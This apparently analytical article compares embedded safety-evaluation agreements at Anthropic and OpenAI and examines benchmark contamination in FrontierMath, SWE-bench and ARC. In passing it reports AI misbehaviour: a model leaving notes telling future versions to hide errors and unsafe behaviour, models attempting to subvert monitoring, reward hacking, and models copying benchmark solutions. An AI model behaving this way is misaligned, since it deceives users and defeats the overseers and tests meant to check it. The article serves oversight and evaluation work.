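Anthropic compares having METR work in its offices to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its power over the company, because bank examiners have legal authority to be on site, whereas METR is there by agreement.

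Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects to the comparison, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, but he thinks six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some areas unreviewed. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

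Krell is probably right that six people can't certify that a whole company is safe, but a team that small can find serious faults, as two researchers did in OpenAI's monitoring system.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights but deeper access. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face and works with Accenture, which it pays.

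According to Infobae, Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio does not yet have that freedom to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied during a review that is supposed to be critical.

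### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for its safety claims. The new agreements also cover training and OpenAI's internal use of models.

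Depending on the task, evaluators can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible. OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. California sued the company that week, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

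#### Apollo: do models work against their developer?

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 500 working days, more than 25 times what the Hugging Face investigators had on site. They will study subversion, a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

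1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

To check the claim about training, Apollo needs the tasks, the rewards and the model's reasoning at the time. The claim about internal use is harder to check, because a lack of recorded attempts means little if the monitors would have missed them. Apollo's conclusion there depends on what it learns about how well the monitors detect attempts.

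The concern has some basis in OpenAI's own findings. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and training results, and let Apollo query intermediate versions of models. This access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. The paper treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on evaluations, internal use and detection.

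#### Transluce: are OpenAI's own tests good enough?

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task). Suppose OpenAI tests a model almost entirely on short conversations and finds it lying in only 1% of them. Transluce could report that the result is accurate but is weak evidence about long tasks, where the model has more to hide.

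Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read their raw reasoning. They can also study selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They may run some of their own tools and tests.

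Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. It must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI therefore keeps residual control over anything the two sides failed to foresee. To protect itself, Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

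#### METR: what did one large training run produce?

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learned from rewards for its performance on tasks. It will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can query checkpoints from the run and read the model's recorded attempts and the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within those limits.

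The task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed in October, which would have included access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in a footnote to its announcement. If a harmful behavior arose in a smaller run or a later stage of training, METR might never see it. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on the test's scope.

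#### Goodfire: help with training

Goodfire will bring its own platform and interpretability researchers to its safety partnership with OpenAI. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, they will use signals from inside the model during training to look for known risks and abnormal behaviour that conventional monitoring may miss. Goodfire calls this work "model forensics".

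Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish some lessons over time. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the comparison seems fair, although the work may still improve safety. A toolmaker that helps fix a model during training is doing a different job from an evaluator who tells the public whether the fix worked.

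### The five arrangements compared

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Look for attempts at subversion | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Look for misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Monitor training, find faults, improve alignment |
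| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Not reported | Not reported |
| Models and data | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training data | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records from one run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
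| Contact with staff | Employees may share as with a colleague | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not reported | Works with OpenAI's researchers; rules not reported |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing | None, under METR's general policy | Not reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
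| Right to publish | Yes, without a veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Yes, after redaction | Some lessons, as work progresses |
| Disputes | METR can criticise redactions in public | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure |

The committee in the Transluce column is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also raise concerns with it directly. Such a committee can overrule a manager who withholds data to avoid embarrassment. It is less useful if the board wants to keep something private, because the agreement names no higher authority.

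### Redaction and attestation

A redaction removes information from a report before publication. In a hypothetical example, Apollo writes that training rewarded a model for switching off a monitor in 14 of 2,000 simulated tasks, and describes those tasks. OpenAI says the figures and description would reveal how it trains its models. The published report then includes only the statement that training sometimes rewarded the model for switching off a monitor.

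Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. If the redaction removes figures, for instance, the conclusion is still true, but readers can't tell whether the problem occurred 14 times or 1,400. Apollo could warn that the missing figures would show this.

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it makes the company look bad. That promise is hard to enforce because an embarrassing detail about training is often also a trade secret. METR's agreement with Anthropic sets out in advance which categories of information can be withheld, which makes it harder to withhold a detail because it is embarrassing. The difference may be small in practice, though, if one of the categories is broad.

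A statement about redactions can preserve some trust when the evidence has to stay secret. METR stated at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers, that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Readers who trust METR's judgement therefore don't have to wonder whether the missing passages would have changed the result. METR and Redwood could not offer the same assurance in their summary of OpenAI's monitoring system.

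Attestation applies to what evaluators learn from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that one of OpenAI's monitors was off for three days in October. Apollo cannot publish this based on the conversation alone. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, or have OpenAI formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

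The rule has a reasonable purpose, because the engineer may be mistaken and the monitor might have moved to a different server and kept working. A formal statement also commits the company, unlike a remark over lunch. But if Apollo's agreed access doesn't cover the logs, OpenAI controls both the logs and the formal statement, the two ways of confirming the story.

A request for attestation could also expose the engineer if only a few people knew about the fault. Employees who understand this may say less. METR's proposal for private staff interviews would reduce the danger, but not remove it when the information itself reveals who shared it.

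In this pilot, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more to Transluce than redaction, because much of the reason for working inside a developer is to study models that outsiders can't reach. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its users far more often than OpenAI's released models, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete report, but not the public.

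### Who keeps improvements to Goodfire's tools?

Goodfire's platform will probably change as its researchers adapt it to OpenAI's models. The terms on who will own those changes and whether Goodfire may use what it learns for other customers do not appear to be public. They matter a good deal because Goodfire, as The Information reported, had discussed a takeover by OpenAI and has Anthropic as a backer.

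Suppose an improvement costs Goodfire 100 and would be worth 120 to OpenAI and 80 to each of two other developers. If Goodfire keeps half the value of each sale, it earns 60 from OpenAI and 40 from each of the others, for a total of 140, which is more than the improvement costs. If the contract reserves the improvement for OpenAI, Goodfire earns only 60 and won't do the work unless OpenAI pays more in advance. A restrictive contract could therefore bring back part of the problem that Goodfire avoided by staying independent.

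OpenAI would have good reason to want some restriction, because software that looks for a fault in a particular part of a network can reveal that the network has that part. As a compromise, Goodfire could keep general improvements, such as faster processing of large models, while OpenAI kept anything that described its own models. Skills are harder to divide than code, because a researcher who has learned where signs of deception tend to appear in one model will probably look in similar places in the next.

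OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". In other industries, such periods usually restrict what people may work on after a sensitive assignment. A similar restriction on Goodfire's researchers would protect OpenAI's secrets but could keep scarce experts from working with other developers for a time. Goodfire could send different people to each customer, but then the customers would benefit less from what Goodfire learned elsewhere.

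### What critics object to

Most of the criticism is that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence, because Transluce is a party to the agreement and has no obvious reason to understate its access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages can show that engineers knew about a fault weeks before anyone put it in a report. An evaluator who sees only finished documents may not learn that there was a problem to ask about.

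Von Arx also criticises the limits on conversations and says that only two of the four organisations seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. If Apollo's team is approached by someone OpenAI has not approved, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. She thinks interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. A pre-approved list works against this because the most useful person to talk to may be someone neither Apollo nor OpenAI's managers thought of.

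The assessments' narrow scope may be their most serious limitation. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Favourable results from all four would therefore leave that question open. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that the assessments aren't truly independent, partly because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. It is right about access, but OpenAI will not write the conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

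#### The dismissed researchers

By 12 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety.

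Korbak later wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why the talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Both men had lost their jobs and may resent the company, but they had first-hand knowledge of its dealings with evaluators.

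Outsiders can't easily tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Even if they did, their dismissal may discourage other employees from speaking freely to evaluators, because it is hard to judge during a conversation where helpful sharing becomes forbidden. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the risks of relying on companies to do so. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so has a professional interest in the issue.

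#### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI said in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said the evaluators had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most for assessing safety claims.

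The lack of standards doesn't explain the narrow terms very well, since Anthropic faced the same problem a month earlier and gave METR wider access, along with the right to examine Anthropic's practices. Some caution is still understandable when four organisations start work at once and at least one of them sells its technology to rivals.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to OpenAI's tests and information on how the results affect decisions to release a model. They have not settled the details. Transluce's current six-week assessment will end in mid-January at the earliest, and its report should list the requests that OpenAI refused.

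## How much of the test should the developer see?

A developer that sees a test can fix the faults it reveals in the model and tell the toolmaker about mistakes in the questions. But the model may also learn the test, and its scores then reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. This happens if the developer deliberately trains the model on the questions or close imitations of them. It can also happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, which may include published test questions.

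Suppose a test has 200 scenarios in which a model could lie to its user, and the model lies in 30 of them. A developer that can read the scenarios may notice that the model lies mostly after it has failed at a task, and may change its training to correct that. If the developer instead trains the model on those 30 scenarios, the lies may disappear from the test but continue in ordinary use. The score improves equally in both cases, and an outsider can tell them apart only with a held-out test set, which contains scenarios the developer has not seen.

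### Who could see FrontierMath?

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, measures mathematical ability, not safety. It is a useful example here because its ownership terms are public.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

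The public learned this in stages. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the sponsor, because it did not yet have OpenAI's permission. It disclosed the partnership in December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025, after complaints. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

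Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development, but nobody outside the company could check, because the held-out set was not finished.

Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that when Epoch ran its own tests in 2025, the best model scored between 15% and 19% and o3 came third. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3. The gap has possible innocent explanations. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

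The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own and see even the held-out problems (*A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). A developer that has the problems without the solutions could still pay mathematicians to solve them, or train on similar problems. His objection would be stronger for a safety test, where the right answer is usually obvious. If a scenario tests whether a model lies, the developer already knows that it should not, so withholding the solution would not protect the test. The toolmaker has to keep the scenario itself secret.

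Epoch later held back more. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch has also promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to publish this information.

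### What can 50 held-out items show?

Suppose a model scores about 60% on 250 items that its developer has seen, and an evaluator then gives it 50 held-out items of the same difficulty. Some difference between the two scores will arise by chance. If p is the share of correct answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of seen and held-out items, the standard error of the difference is

√(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = 0.076,

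or 7.6 percentage points. A difference is clear evidence at the 95% level if it exceeds about twice the standard error, here 15 points. The model would have to score 45% or less on the held-out items.

| Held-out items | Standard error | Gap needed for clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 5.8 points | 11 points |
| 250 | 4.4 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

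With 50 held-out items, an evaluator would miss a real advantage of 10 points about three times in four. Increasing the held-out set to 250 items helps a lot. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from the 250 seen items, and even an unlimited held-out set could not reduce the gap needed for detection below 6 points.

A small held-out set can miss rare misbehaviour, as can a short black-box test. If a model passes every scenario its developer has seen but misbehaves in 4% of new ones, it has a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of passing a held-out set of 50 scenarios.

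Epoch's results for GPT-5.4 Pro are close to the worked example. In the three easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. With only 53 problems in the second group, the 10-point gap is not statistically significant.

In Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of those OpenAI had seen. Epoch AI also considers this difference insignificant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and 5 of the 28 seen ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this result as no evidence of overfitting, which means learning the test instead of the skill.

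A model's lower score on the problems its developer has seen doesn't rule out overfitting, because the held-out problems may be easier. Models from Anthropic or Google could help settle this, because their developers have seen neither group. If those models also do much better on the held-out problems, the two groups differ in difficulty.

### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI's 2026 audits of two coding tests support both sides of the argument about exposure. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, draws each task from a real bug in an open-source program. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built this set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older test and keeping 500.

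The audit found clear signs that models had been exposed to the test. GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Google's model needed only the identification number to do this for one task.

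OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. A correct repair that used another name would fail, so on tasks like this a model that remembers the original repair can outscore a more skilled model that has never seen it.

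OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of its 731 public tasks to be broken. In a separate review, engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share at about 30% and withdraws the recommendation. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs passed. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the programs' revision histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test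 is broken*.

Anyone could have found these faults because the tasks were public, but publishing a test doesn't oblige anyone to correct it. In the discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who checked every task reports that 15% to 24% were unsolvable and that the maintainers never replied to a message about it.

A developer's audit can also be one-sided. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for faults among tasks that its own model tended to fail, so most corrections would raise scores. Doing the same in a safety test would be more dangerous. Suppose a test reports misbehaviour in 40 of 1,000 scenarios, and the developer correctly shows that 25 of those are false alarms. If nobody checks the 960 passes, the count falls to 15 and leaves out any misbehaviour that the grader missed, making the result too favourable.

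Secret tests have faults too. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. OpenAI had been able to see most of the problems for more than a year, but that access had not been enough to get the errors corrected. Epoch found many of them through its own review, which used AI to flag suspicious problems for people to check (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A toolmaker can run a similar review, or hire specialists under a confidentiality agreement, without showing the test to any developer.

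### Four arrangements in use

#### Fully open tools

Anyone can read Petri's default scenarios and the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Users can therefore check the toolmaker's work, but they have to trust developers not to train on the test items. The toolmaker can't charge for items that anyone can copy, but it can still sell support, hosting and tests written for a particular customer.

#### Private tests run by the toolmaker

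Epoch ran Tier 4 on a Google system for mathematicians, entering the problems and collecting the answers itself. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, and that its developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

A developer that can't see the questions has to trust the toolmaker's grading. In January 2026, Epoch discovered that its grader had rejected correct answers from five OpenAI models to one Tier 4 problem, and changed their scores. Such a developer would have trouble finding an error like this. The toolmaker in turn has to trust the developer not to keep questions that pass through its interface. The toolmaker can avoid that risk if the model is open, which is why Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers.

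The toolmaker can sell test runs. Epoch AI says that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, and that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result.

#### Semi-private sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, publishes puzzles that test whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has public tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which it has to send to the developers' computers. It uses the fully private set for its competition.

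ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires developers to agree not to retain any of the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway. The foundation therefore releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap can indicate that the semi-private ones have leaked. For outside entries on ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within 3 points. At a score near 50%, the standard error on 120 tasks is 4.6 points, so honest entries could fail this rule by chance unless the two sets are very closely matched.

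This arrangement depends on the developer's cooperation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required data retention. In early September 2026, the model still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). A strict secrecy rule can therefore leave the public with no independent result.

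ARC Prize relies on donations, some from AI developers, and promises that donors get no privileged access to its hidden tasks. A commercial toolmaker could likewise give its customers no privileged access to hidden tasks, while selling them test runs and a verified badge for the results.

#### Open software with secret scenarios

Epoch runs its secret problems on Inspect and publishes its own code and full logs for a few sample problems. Readers can check the instructions and the scoring method, and have to trust Epoch only about the quality of the secret problems. An evaluator could do the same with Petri by writing private seed instructions. The software's maintainers earn nothing directly from this, but evaluators can charge for running the tests and writing new scenarios.

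| Arrangement | Who must trust whom | What the toolmaker can still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open tool | The public trusts developers not to train on the items | Support, hosting, tests made to order |
| Private test run by the toolmaker | Developers and the public trust the toolmaker's questions and grading; the toolmaker trusts developers not to keep the questions | Test runs, or the items themselves |
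| Semi-private set | The same, with more reliance on developers to delete what they receive | Test runs, verified results |
| Open software, secret scenarios | Everyone trusts the quality of the scenarios but can check the method | Test runs, new scenarios |

Open software with secret scenarios seems the best compromise for most safety tests. Many people can look for faults in the software, and the evaluator can publish old scenarios for inspection once it has replaced them. However, the evaluator needs steady funding, because each set of scenarios is useful for only a short time.

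A toolmaker can also sell the items, as Epoch did. The payment covers the cost of writing them, but the toolmaker's later results for any developer that buys them become less convincing. Selling only the older items would reduce this conflict, as would an agreement to hold back a large random sample from the start. Random selection would also make the seen and held-out items comparable in difficulty.

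By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% for *GPT‑6 Astra* on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the test could hardly distinguish between the best models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that nobody had solved when they were chosen, so there were no solutions to leak or memorise. Safety evaluators can't copy this method directly, because their difficulty is inventing situations that are new to the model.
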